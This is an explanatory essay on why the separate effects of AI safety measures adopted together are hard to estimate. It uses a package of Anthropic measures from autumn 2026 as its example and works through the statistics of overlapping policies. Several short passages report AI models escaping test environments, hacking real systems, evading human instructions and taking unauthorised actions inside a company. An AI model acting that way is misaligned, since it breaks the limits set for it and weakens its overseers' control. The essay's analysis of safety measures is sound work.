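# Separating the Effects of AI Safety Measures Adopted Together

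## Why the effects of measures adopted together are hard to separate

When a company or a government takes several steps against the same harm within a few weeks, and the harm then becomes rarer, it is hard to tell which steps caused the decline. Epidemiologists and economists have struggled with this problem for decades. In AI, it concerns safety measures, which are the rules, safeguards and practices that companies and governments adopt to reduce harm from AI. A package is a set of measures that start together or in quick succession. Analysts usually measure the harm by counting incidents, events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Most of the evidence is observational, meaning that it comes from records of what happened rather than from experiments. Analysts can sometimes use these records to estimate the effect of each measure separately. Often they can estimate only the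 combined effect of the package, and sometimes they can't estimate either.

### Anthropic's package of autumn 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put together a package of this kind in the autumn of 2026. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced ("frontier") models.

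On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described further measures the company was taking. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, improved. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on making later models more capable.

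The package included at least seven measures, some of which did not make headlines. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had made its models harder to steal.

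| Measure | Timing | Harm it should bear on most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Announcements on 18 September (Accenture) and 15 October (METR) | Failings that the company overlooks |
| Pretraining delay | From November to January or later | Harm from the next generation of models, or from its theft |
| Pause in general release | Before 30 November, until filters improve | Misuse by customers |
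| Limits on staff use of one model | Before 30 November | Unauthorised actions by the model inside the company |
| 14-day wait | Announcement on 30 November | Progress too fast for safety work to keep up |
| Transfer of staff to safety work | Over several months, still under way | All of these |
| Tighter internal security | Before 30 November | Theft of models |

If incidents involving Claude fell in 2027, the timing would do little to show which step was responsible. Even the arrival of the evaluators has no single date. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) came out four weeks before the METR announcement, and METR had already been reviewing the company's risk reports for a year. The product was also changing. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists one new Claude model in September, another in October and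 two more on 9 November.

The kind of incident that became rarer would be a better clue. A drop in misuse by customers could hardly be due to the pretraining delay, which affects a model that nobody can use yet. But better filters, a paused release and a hundred extra people on safety work could each explain it.

### What an effect is, and what gets in the way of measuring it

The causal effect of a measure is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, all else equal. Nobody observes the outcome without the measure, so every method for estimating effects has to infer it, and people can disagree about it even when they agree on everything that did happen.

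The pretraining delay is an example. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay had no effect. The commenter offered no evidence, and another replied that such a public deception would invite a whistleblower. Even a sincere delay can have a small effect, because the company's other research continues. Amodei conceded in a footnote, which Rojas quotes, that smaller-scale work would make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

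Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects of two parts of the package separately, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure that Lifland considers slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates are based on assumptions about how research accelerates, with no incident data, and they measure delay rather than harm.

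The most familiar obstacle with incident data is confounding, which occurs when something else influences both the adoption of a measure and the outcome. This can distort the measure's apparent effect or create a false one. One possible confounder for the autumn package is the summer before it, when, as Johnson reports, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Amodei denies that any incident prompted the pretraining delay. But Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes mounting pressure on the industry after models appeared to evade human instructions, and such pressure can shape a package without prompting any one step in it. If the summer was bad partly by chance, incidents would have dropped afterwards whatever Anthropic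 did, and the measures would look more effective than they are.

The other possible confounder is the speed of AI progress. Amodei's September essay cites AI's drastic advance since the summer as a reason to slow down. Faster progress plausibly also leads to more incidents, since more capable models do more things in more places. If so, the measures could work well and still look useless, because the number of incidents would rise anyway. Nobody knows which of the two distortions is larger.

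Comparing companies would help if they had adopted different mixes of measures, but mostly they have not. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, tracks the components that the companies' safety policies share, and in 2026 several companies, including Anthropic, pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Measures tend to be in force at the same places and times, which statisticians call collinearity, and this leaves little data on one without the other. If eighteen of twenty companies had either both embedded evaluators and strict misuse filters or neither, only the remaining two would provide data on the separate effects, and their results could also reflect whatever else is unusual about them.

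If companies always let in evaluators and tighten their filters on the same day, the records are equally consistent with the evaluators causing the whole change and with the filters causing it, and more conversations would not help distinguish the two. The separate effects are then not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind, with the stated assumptions, would not fix each effect at a single value. Having too little data is a different problem. If a lottery gave evaluators to five companies out of ten, the evaluators' effect would be identified, but the estimate would be imprecise because ten companies are few. More companies would make that estimate more precise, but they would not help separate the effects of two measures that always start together.

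Incident counts also depend on exposure, the amount of use over which incidents could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. If there are forty incidents in each of two years but use doubles in the second, the rate has halved. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that raw counts combine how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much use there is, and how readily people report what goes wrong.

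Dividing the number of incidents by exposure solves part of this problem, but it can also hide a benefit. Restricting staff use of a risky model works by cutting exposure, and a rate per hour of use would miss that. Embedded evaluators may also change what gets reported. Anthropic lists reporting incidents among the things these evaluators can do, so their arrival could raise the number of incidents that reach a database or a regulator while the true number falls.

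### Three questions that sound alike

"Did it work?" can be a question about the whole package, one measure by itself, or what one measure adds when the others are already in force, which is its additional effect. The answers can differ widely. Suppose a company would have 100 incidents a year with no measures, 60 with only misuse filters, and 70 with only evaluators. With both, it would have 50, because the evaluators mostly spot problems that the filters would have stopped anyway.

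Together, the filters and evaluators prevent 50 incidents a year. The filters prevent 40 alone, but only 20 on top of the evaluators. The evaluators prevent 30 alone, but only 10 on top of the filters. The effects of each measure alone add up to 70, which is more than the two prevent together, while their additional effects add up to 30, which is less. Any division of the 50 between the two measures is therefore a convention. A researcher who has data only from companies with both measures or neither can observe the 100 incidents a year with neither and the 50 with both, but not the 60 with only the filters or the 70 with only the evaluators.

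Measures can also strengthen each other rather than overlap, so that each has a larger effect when added to the other than it has alone. A 14-day wait probably achieves little for safety if nobody examines the model during those days, and evaluators achieve less if the model is already working on its successor by the time they report.

Whether a decision-maker needs to know the combined effect of a package or the additional effect of one measure depends on the decision. Amodei wants a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and a way to pace development at the frontier. A legislator who must vote for or against the whole bill needs to know only its combined effect. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also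 thinks federal law should be a floor and that states should mostly be free to go further. A state considering one more rule needs to know what that rule would add to the federal law. A company reviewing its costs also needs to know what each measure adds. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity for embedded evaluation, and whether this is worth the money depends on what the evaluators find that filters and internal monitoring would have missed.

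The effect of a measure alone matters to someone who has no measures in place and can adopt only one, such as a small developer or a new regulator. Few decisions about frontier models are like that. Yet a ranking of measures by effectiveness encourages readers to assume it shows what each measure would do alone, even when the data come from places with a dozen measures in force.

The effect of a measure depends on its size. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is trying out one of 14 days. In Lifland's model, the longer wait delays the automation of AI research by about two months instead of two weeks, so experience with a 14-day wait would be weak evidence of what a 90-day wait would do.

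### The pandemic as a comparison

The largest attempt so far to separate the effects of simultaneous measures concerns COVID-19. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools, banned gatherings and ordered people to stay at home. Researchers call these pandemic measures "non-pharmaceutical interventions" (NPIs). Their effects were hard to separate for the same reasons. Governments acted when they saw deaths rising, which led to confounding, and they adopted many measures at once, which led to collinearity.

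But the pandemic researchers also had major advantages. Dozens of governments chose from much the same list of measures and started them some weeks apart, not always in the same order, while health authorities counted cases and deaths every day. Where researchers could not separate the effects of measures under those conditions, they are unlikely to succeed with AI incidents, so the pandemic studies are a useful guide to how much to hope for. Abraham and colleagues recall, however, that the data could not support precise estimates in real time, and that health agencies relied instead on broad phases such as acceleration, peak and decline to decide what to do.

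Separating effects is harder in AI because there are few frontier companies and they watch each other closely. Amodei's strategy relies on that attention. He describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices had won them over, after which those companies become more interested in the practice. An effect on companies that did not themselves adopt a measure is called a spillover. If the strategy works, Anthropic's rivals also become safer, so the difference between them and Anthropic shrinks even as the measure does more good.

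The technology also changes faster than the virus did. New variants of the virus took months to spread, whereas Anthropic released four models between September and early November while it was still introducing its measures. Serious harms are rare and slow to be reported, even for self-driving cars, where records are unusually good. Abraham and colleagues counted 75 incidents in 128 months, with none in 57% of the months and an average delay of 170 days before a report. With that delay, an incident on 1 December 2026 would be reported in late May 2027.

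The companies hold much of the remaining evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. That assessment concerned the speed of research rather than incidents.

The most basic difference between AI incidents and epidemics is that AI has no equivalent of the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Because today's infections come from earlier ones, an epidemic with a known reproduction number follows a fairly predictable path, and a researcher can calculate roughly where it would have gone had nothing changed. Incomplete counting does limited damage to this calculation. Even if one country records half of its infections and its neighbour a tenth, both sets of figures grow or shrink at the true rate as long as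 each share stays steady. AI incidents do not generally cause further incidents, so a researcher has no equation for projecting from the autumn of 2026 how many incidents Anthropic would have had in 2027 without its package. That estimate has to come from other companies, other places or earlier months.

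## When two measures can be told apart in principle

Analysts usually combine comparisons across companies, places and months in one regression. The standard version relates the rate of incidents to the company or place, the date and the measures in force. With two measures, A and B, it looks like this:

log R(i,t) = p(i) + d(t) + a·A(i,t) + b·B(i,t)

The letter i stands for a company or place and t for a date, such as a month. R(i,t) is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure, for example per million conversations, and log is the natural logarithm. The place term p(i) covers everything that keeps the rate at company i high or low, such as a riskier set of customers. The date term d(t) covers whatever raises or lowers the rate everywhere in month t. A(i,t) equals 1 if company i has measure A in force in month t and 0 otherwise, and B(i,t) works the same way for measure B. The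 effects of A and B that the analyst wants to know are a and b.

Logarithms turn percentage changes into amounts that can be added. An effect of −0.1 multiplies the rate by about 0.90, a cut of about 10%. An effect of −0.4 is a cut of 33%, and the two effects add to −0.5, a cut of 39%. Zero has no logarithm, and many months have no incidents, so analysts model the expected rate rather than the observed one, usually with Poisson regression. Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021) apply the same structure to pairs of American state laws on opioids in *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies*, but they model the death rate itself rather than its logarithm.

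Suppose a company's rate falls from 100 incidents per million conversations to 72 when it adopts A, while the rates of companies that change nothing fall by 20%. The place term accounts for the company's starting level of 100, and the date term accounts for the general fall, which alone would have brought its rate to 80. The remaining drop from 80 to 72 is 10%, so a is about −0.1. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that adopted a measure with the change in places that did not.

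The result is a causal effect only under strong assumptions, which *Choosing an analytic approach* (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, 2025) sets out for evaluations of state laws. The measure must have no effect before it starts and no spillovers to non-adopters. Another assumption, known as parallel trends, is that the adopters would have followed the same trend as the non-adopters without the measure. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody can observe how the adopters would have fared without the measure. Similar trends before adoption are reassuring but don't prove that the trends would have stayed similar. If a company brings in evaluators because its models are improving faster than its rivals' models, the date term covers only the progress they share, and the estimated effect of the evaluators includes the company's extra progress.

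Whether two trends are parallel also depends on the scale. On a log scale, trends are parallel when the percentage changes are equal, so a company going from 100 incidents to 120 is on the same trend as one going from 10 to 12. In raw counts, the second company would have to reach 30 to match the first.

### Measures that always start together

If every company that adopts A adopts B on the same day, A(i,t) and B(i,t) are equal in every row of the data. The last two terms of the model then combine into one, (a + b)·A(i,t), and the data identify only the sum of the two effects.

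More data would only make the estimate of the sum more precise. If the sum is −0.5, the true effects could be the −0.1 and −0.4 above, but they could also be +0.3 and −0.8, in which case A makes incidents 35% more common and B more than offsets the increase. Statistical software typically drops one of the two variables, and the coefficient on the other then equals the whole sum. A reader who sees only the final table could easily mistake this for the effect of one measure. To divide the sum, an analyst needs information from outside the data, such as a prior about how large each effect is likely to be.

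Even a single measure can also be impossible to separate from the other terms in the model. If all the frontier companies let in evaluators in the same month, no company remains for comparison, and the effect of the evaluators is indistinguishable from the effect of anything else that changed that month. Similarly, if a company has had a measure since the records began, the measure's effect is indistinguishable from the effects of the company's other permanent features.

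### Measures that usually start together

Measures rarely coincide perfectly, and then the data do identify both effects, though sometimes with very little precision. Take away from A and B everything that the place and date terms can predict, and let r be the correlation between what remains of each. Compared with the case of no correlation, the variance of each estimate is larger by a factor of

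1 / (1 − r²)

Only the part of A's variation that B does not share helps to estimate A's effect. That part is 1 − r² of the total, where r is the correlation between A and B. At r = 0.95 it is just under a tenth, so the analyst needs about ten times as much data to get the same precision as with uncorrelated measures.

The table below shows this calculation for a measure with an estimated effect of −0.1 (a cut of about 10%) and a standard error of 0.1 when r is zero.

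| Correlation r | Factor on the variance | 95% interval for the effect of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% cut to 10% rise |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 28% cut to 13% rise |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 42% cut to 42% rise |
| 0.95 | 10 | 52% cut to 70% rise |
| 0.99 | 50 | 77% cut to 263% rise |

A moderate correlation between the two measures reduces precision only slightly. Most of the loss comes above 0.9, where a small change in r has a large effect. The variance grows fivefold as r rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and in a small dataset one company that adopts A without B could account for that difference in r. The estimate would then depend heavily on that company and on anything else unusual about it.

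When r is high, the sum of the two effects can be estimated much more precisely than either effect alone, because an estimate that is too low for A comes with one that is too high for B, and the errors nearly cancel. If A and B vary equally in the data, the standard error of the sum at r = 0.95 is still about 0.1. With effects of −0.1 and −0.4, the 95% interval for the package would run from a 26% cut in incidents to a 50% cut, even though the interval for A alone includes both halving incidents and raising them by more than half. A table that lists only the separate effects could show two statistically insignificant results when the package clearly works.

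### Leaving one measure out

An analyst who gets such wide intervals may be tempted to drop B from the regression. The interval for A then shrinks, but the estimate is now of something else:

apparent effect of A = a + s·b

The slope s is how much more often B is in force where A is than where A is not, again after removing the place and date terms. If nine in ten companies that adopt A also adopt B, and no other company adopts B, s is 0.9.

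Suppose the true effects are −0.1 for A and −0.4 for B. If B is left out of the regression, the apparent effect of A is −0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.4) = −0.46, so a measure that cuts incidents by about 10% appears to cut them by 37%. With a standard error of 0.1, the 95% interval runs from a 23% cut to a 48% cut. This excludes the true effect, and more data would narrow the interval around the wrong value. With B in the regression and r at 0.9, the interval would run from a 42% cut to a 42% rise, which includes the true effect but is too wide to be of much use for deciding whether to adopt A.

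Leaving out one measure can also hide the benefit of another. Suppose A cuts incidents by 26% (an effect of −0.3), while B is a reporting rule that raises the number of recorded incidents by 35% (+0.3) without changing the true number. With the same slope of 0.9, A would appear to cut incidents by only 3% if B were left out. An analyst who lists only the measures meant to reduce incidents would miss the reporting rule.

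Omitting a measure from a study can distort the results even if that measure targets a different outcome. Griffin and colleagues give the example of laws that widen access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. State programmes that monitor prescriptions target prescribing, but they also reduce overdoses indirectly, so a study of naloxone laws that ignores them can misestimate the laws' effect on overdoses.

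### Which combinations the data must contain

To separate A from B, a researcher needs companies or places that move between different combinations of the two, and others that keep the same combination for comparison. The table shows what a researcher can identify from each set of combinations, provided that each effect is the same everywhere and does not change over time. Two measures interact if having one changes the percentage effect of the other.

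| Combinations observed | If the measures may interact | If they do not interact |
|---|---|---|
| Neither; both | Effect of the package | Effect of the package |
| A; both | What B adds to A | Effect of B |
| Neither; A; both | Effect of A alone, and what B adds to A | Effects of A and of B |
| Neither; A; B | Effect of each alone | Effects of A, of B and of the package |
| Neither; A; B; both | All of these, and the interaction | All of these, with a check that there is no interaction |

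If the measures do not interact, a researcher can separate their effects by observing cases with neither measure, with A alone, and with both. To test whether they interact, the researcher must also observe cases with B alone. The model then needs a further term, c·A(i,t)·B(i,t), which applies only where both measures are in force.

In the earlier example, a company had 100 incidents a year with no measures, 60 with only misuse filters, 70 with only evaluators and 50 with both. If the two did not interact, having both would leave 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 incidents. The actual figure was 50, so c is about +0.17. A researcher who never saw evaluators without filters would have only the figures 100, 60 and 50, and would conclude that evaluators cut incidents by 17%. That is correct for the effect of adding evaluators to filters, but it understates the effect of evaluators alone, which is 30%.

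The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Someone who counted incidents prevented, rather than percentages, would expect both measures together to prevent 70 and leave 30. The result of 50 falls much further short of that expectation. "No interaction" is therefore an assumption tied to a particular model, and two analysts can disagree about it even when they have the same four numbers.

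Little evidence from other fields supports the assumption. Smoking bans, tobacco taxes and similar policies have been in force together for decades, yet *Strengthening tobacco control research* describes the evidence on how they interact as very limited and mixed.

Sometimes one combination never occurs because the measures are always adopted in the same order. Griffin and colleagues give the example of American states, which have legalised recreational cannabis only after medical cannabis. No data therefore exist on recreational legalisation alone. A state that already allows medical use does not need such data, because it only needs to know the additional effect of legalising recreational use. But the fixed order makes the estimates for both laws depend more on the assumption that the first law's effect stays the same after the second takes effect.

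The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of measures. Anthropic's autumn package had at least seven measures, so there are at least 128 combinations. For seven measures that don't interact, eight suitable combinations would be enough in principle to separate the effects, one for the baseline and one for each effect. If every pair could interact, 29 would be needed. There are fewer frontier companies than that, although one company can use several combinations over time.

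### Start dates that are not really dates

All of this assumes that a measure takes full effect at once. Most measures build up gradually, and companies may begin to comply before the official date or long after it. If the gap between two measures is short, even a modest delay can lead an analyst to attribute the effect of one to the other.

Suppose A starts on 1 January and B, which has no effect, starts on 1 March. A's effect is −0.1 in January, −0.2 in February, −0.3 in March and its full −0.4 from April on. An analyst who has a year of data and codes each measure as on or off would compare the average effect in the two months with A only, which is −0.15, with the average in the ten months with both, which is −0.39. The estimates would be −0.15 for A and −0.24 for B, so A would appear to cut incidents by 14% instead of 33%, and B by 21% instead of zero. The estimated total of −0.39 would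 still be close to the true full effect of −0.4.

Early compliance has the opposite effect. If A did nothing and companies began complying with B in February, with its full effect of −0.4, the months with only A would average −0.2. The regression would then credit each measure with −0.2.

An analyst who knows how a measure's effect builds up can code the measure to match. Griffin and colleagues code a law that starts in the middle of a year as a fraction of that year, and for gradual laws they let the variable rise from 0 to 1 over three years. But in their simulations the coding always matches how the effects really build up, and analysts of real laws can't count on that. A more cautious approach is to estimate a separate effect for each month since adoption. This needs a lot of data, and it can't separate the measures if B always follows A by exactly two months, because an immediate effect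 of B is then indistinguishable from a delayed effect of A. The gap has to vary, with B arriving after two months in one place and after ten in another.

Slow reporting, as in the self-driving records, makes the dates even less precise. If an analyst dates incidents by when they were reported, a fall in incidents may show up only after a company has adopted its next measure.

### When effects differ from place to place

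So far we have assumed that each measure has the same effect everywhere. In reality, misuse filters probably have a larger effect at a company with many malicious customers than at one with few. If a single measure is assigned by lottery, a suitable regression still gives an average of the different effects. But when one regression includes several measures, the estimate for A can also pick up differences in the effect of B. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024) call this contamination bias in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*.

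The simplest case comes from de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments*. It has four groups and two periods, with no measures in the first period. With made-up figures for four companies, it could look like this:

| Company | Measures adopted | Incidents before | Incidents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 100 | 100 |
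| 2 | A | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | B | 100 | 82 |
| 4 | A and B | 100 | 55 |

Suppose that A does nothing at any company, and that B works better at company 4 than at company 3 because company 4 had more misuse to stop. The regression's estimate for A is the average of two comparisons. Comparing company 2 with company 1 correctly gives zero. Comparing company 4 with company 3 gives −0.4, entirely because B works better at company 4. The average is −0.2, so A appears to cut incidents by 18% even though it does nothing.

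A and B are uncorrelated across the four companies (r = 0), so collinearity does not cause the bias, and the variance formula does not reveal it. Adding more companies of the same four types would not remove the bias.

Adding the interaction term helps here, because the estimate for A then rests only on companies 1 and 2 and comes out at zero. But the interaction comes out at −0.4, which looks as though A makes B work better. The real explanation is that company 4 is different, but with one company per combination, the data fit both explanations equally well. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille also show that adding the interaction does not generally solve the problem over longer periods. In the real dataset they study, it makes the contamination worse.

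Contamination can arise even if no company ever has both measures. In another of their examples, one group adopts A in the third period, while the other adopts B in the second and keeps it. The regression compares the two groups' changes between the second and third periods. If A has no effect and the effect of B grows from −0.2 to −0.5, the second group improves by 0.3 while the first does not change. The estimate for A is therefore +0.3, which wrongly implies that A raises incidents by 35%.

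Random assignment does not always let a regression separate the effects of two treatments. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe two equally large schools that assign pupils by lottery to a small class, a normal class with a teaching aide, or a normal class without one. The first school puts 5% of its pupils in small classes and the second 45%, while each gives 45% an aide. Small classes have no effect in either school. Aides raise test scores by one unit in the second school and have no effect in the first. A regression with a term for each treatment and a term for the school nevertheless estimates that small classes lower scores by 0.47 units. No pupil can get both treatments, and the odds of assignment differ between the schools, so a single school term cannot properly adjust for both treatments.

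Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues re-analysed nine published datasets and found substantial contamination in two of the three observational studies, but no evidence of it in any of the six randomised trials. The sample is small, and the observational studies all concerned racial disparities rather than laws or safety rules. Still, the pattern makes sense. In the trial they examine most closely, the bias was small because the odds of each treatment varied little, not because the treatments worked equally well everywhere. Companies choose their safety measures for their own reasons, so the odds of adopting a given measure probably vary a lot between them.

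### Remedies and what they cost

Contamination also means that including every measure in the regression does not always reduce bias. Adding an omitted measure removes bias if effects are constant. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that if effects vary, adding it can make the bias worse, but leaving out a measure can also cause bias, even if that measure is uncorrelated with the one under study.

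Their example is a study by Hotz and Xiao of how the rules for daycare centres affected the revenue of people who look after children at home, to whom the rules do not apply. The study covers the 50 American states and the District of Columbia in 1987, 1992 and 1997. One rule set a minimum number of years of schooling for centre directors, and another set a minimum number of staff per child. In a regression with both rules and no other controls, each extra year of required schooling appears to lower home daycare revenue by about 0.57 million dollars, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.85 million. Without the staffing rule and two related variables, the estimate is close to zero.

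The long regression is less trustworthy than the short one. Its estimate is a weighted sum of the effects in 127 combinations of state and year, and 83 of the weights are negative, so a rise in revenue in any of those 83 combinations would lower the estimate. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille calculate how wrong each regression could be if no effect exceeded a given size, and the largest possible error is almost five times as large for the long regression as for the short one. An analyst can compute such weights from the adoption dates alone, before looking at any outcomes. A regression with many large negative weights is a poor basis for a claim about any single measure.

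They propose using only clean comparisons instead. To estimate the effect of A, the analyst looks for places where A changes while every other measure stays the same, and compares them with places that started with the same measures and changed nothing over the same period. For evaluators at AI companies, the analyst would compare a company that let them in without changing its filters with companies that had the same filters and no evaluators throughout. Differences in how well the filters work would then not bias the estimate, as long as the companies would have followed the same trend without the evaluators.

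In the daycare data, only five of the 127 combinations of state and year meet this standard. Most of the others fail because the state never changed its schooling requirement. The estimate is −0.03 million dollars, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to +0.81 million. That interval is about three times as wide as the one from the long regression and includes large effects in both directions. A further assumption about trends allows similar comparisons backwards in time, which raises the number of usable combinations to ten and narrows the interval to between −0.13 and +0.09 million. This result differs clearly from the original, so the assumption that the rules have the same effect everywhere does not hold.

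The basic version of this estimator assumes that past measures do not affect today's outcome. Versions without that assumption exist for several measures, according to *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021). Similar methods can handle laws that start at different times in different states. These methods need places where the other measures stay unchanged for longer, and such places are harder to find.

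Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer remedies that lose less data. The simplest is to study one treatment at a time, comparing only the people who got it with those who got no treatment. Another is to let each effect vary with the characteristics of the people or places and then average the results. But these methods require treatment to be assigned partly by chance, so that among otherwise similar people or places, some have it and some do not. A lottery provides that variation, but a regression with place and date terms leaves none, because a law is either in force in a given state and month or it is not. For such regressions, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues refer readers to difference-in-differences methods like the one above.

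Frontier AI companies would provide very few cases for a clean comparison. METR's evaluators arrived at Anthropic amid several other changes, so a researcher would need another company that brought in evaluators over a few months when little else changed.

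## How often policies overlap, and what simulations show

There are too few frontier AI companies to show how closely safety measures typically overlap, but public health researchers have measured the overlap among hundreds of social policies. In *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*, Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021) screened 6,794 articles from ten journals and found 55 studies of how a social policy affected health. They looked for databases recording when and where governments had adopted those policies and related ones. The 13 databases they obtained cover 502 policies, on subjects from pensions to tobacco, in countries, American states, counties and cities. The smallest database lists 6 policies on child benefits, and the largest lists 134 gun laws.

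### How closely social policies move together

For each policy, Matthay and colleagues calculated how well the other policies in the same database predict where and when it is in force. The result, R², is 0 if the others predict nothing and 1 if they predict the policy perfectly. For 65% of the policies it was above 0.90, which by the variance formula in the previous section means at least a tenfold loss of precision. (For yes-or-no policies they used a similar statistic from logistic regression, so this conversion is rough.)

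Overlap differed a lot between subjects. The median R² was 0.19 for child benefits, but about 0.9 or higher in eight of the 13 databases. State rules on recreational cannabis overlapped most, and four of them coincided perfectly.

Cannabis rules overlap so much partly because most of them are provisions of a single law. A state where cannabis is illegal has no rules on its packaging, warning labels or sales taxes, and legalisation introduces many of them at once. An AI safety act that requires audits, incident reports and published safety plans would produce the same pattern. Policies that are alternatives overlap less. For example, countries with child tax credits tended not to have child tax allowances.

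### Where the 57-fold figure comes from

Matthay and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much this overlap increases the variance of estimates. They generated a health outcome for every place and date. The policy under study had no effect on this outcome, and one other policy explained 10% of its variation. They regressed the outcome on all the policies in the database, with place and date terms, and recorded the variance of the estimated effect of the policy under study. Then they shuffled each policy's values at random across places and dates to remove the overlap, and reran the regression. Over 1,000 repetitions for each policy, the median ratio of the first variance to the second was 57.

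A 57-fold increase in variance makes the standard error about 7.5 times as large, so a margin of error of 5 percentage points grows to 38. A researcher with 50 states would need 2,850 to recover the lost precision with more data of the same kind.

The ratio varied widely between policies. Overlap raised the variance by only 7% for national child tax rebates, but by so much for family leave that the estimates were effectively indeterminate. The median also covers all the policies, so the gun laws, which make up more than a quarter of them, strongly influence it.

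Part of the factor of 57 comes from the place and date terms rather than from overlap. Real policies usually stay in force once a government adopts them, so these terms absorb much of their variation. Shuffling scatters each policy at random, which leaves the terms almost nothing to absorb. If many states adopted a single policy at dates spread evenly over the whole period, the place and date terms would absorb two-thirds of its variation and triple the variance of its estimated effect, even with no other policy in the model. If the policies in the databases followed that pattern, overlap would account for a factor of about 19, and the place and date terms for the remaining factor of 3.

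The regressions also control for every other policy in the database, which for a gun law means up to 133 policies. A researcher with good reason to think only ten of them affect the outcome could control for just those ten and lose less precision, but would risk leaving out one that matters.

The study understates the problem in two other ways. The software dropped some policies that other policies predicted perfectly or almost perfectly. Each database also covers only one subject and one level of government, but a researcher studying suicide might have to control for both gun laws and unemployment benefits, at the state and federal levels.

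### What researchers do about it

Griffin and colleagues cite a companion review by Matthay's group, which found that only a third of social policy studies explicitly considered other policies adopted at the same time. An earlier review of 145 opioid policy studies found that 94 controlled for no other policy.

Studies that control for other policies may choose different ones. Griffin and colleagues compare two studies of programmes that monitor opioid prescriptions. One controlled for laws against "pill mills" (clinics that prescribe opioids freely), the expansion of Medicaid, a new formulation of the painkiller OxyContin, and Medicare's drug coverage. The other controlled for naloxone laws, legal protection for people who report an overdose, rules on examining and identifying patients, and medical marijuana laws. The two lists don't overlap, so the studies could reach different conclusions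 about monitoring programmes simply because they used different controls.

Matthay's group has described several ways to deal with overlap, in the 2021 paper, in Matthay and Glymour (2022), *Causal Inference Challenges and New Directions for Epidemiologic Research*, and in a plain-language summary, Evidence for Action's *Evaluating the health effects of co-occurring social policies*. The table applies these methods to AI safety measures.

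| Approach | Possible use with AI | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Study people whom only one measure affects | Compare users of a product that has the new filter with users of one that does not | Single effect, for those users |
| Study an outcome that only one measure should change | Use attempted thefts of models to judge internal security | Single effect, on that outcome |
| Record how much of a measure is in force | Count evaluators, or days of waiting | Single effect, per unit |
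| Ask what a delay would have changed | Suppose each company had adopted its filters six months later | Single effect, of timing |
| Follow the steps by which a measure works | Count the flaws evaluators find, the repairs and the later incidents | Single effect |
| Start the measure at random times | Draw lots for which region gets a filter first | Single effect |
| Treat measures that go together as one | Compare companies that have the whole package with the rest | Package |
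| Score overall strictness | Give a company a point for each measure | Package, as a general level |

Looking at a more specific outcome is probably the easiest of these methods, and it has worked for a tax credit for low earners in the United States. States tend to change this credit along with other welfare policies, but most of the money arrives in February, March and April. Matthay and colleagues describe a study by Rehkopf and others that compared the health of eligible and ineligible people in those months and in the rest of the year. Other welfare policies do not follow that schedule, so they could hardly explain a health difference that does. However, the method can detect only short-term effects.

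Governments or companies that have all adopted a measure can still differ in how much of it they use. Researchers have estimated the health effects of unemployment benefits from differences in the maximum payment, although states tend to adopt such benefits together with other welfare policies. Doing the same for AI safety measures would require companies to publish details such as how many evaluators they admit and what share of conversations their filters check.

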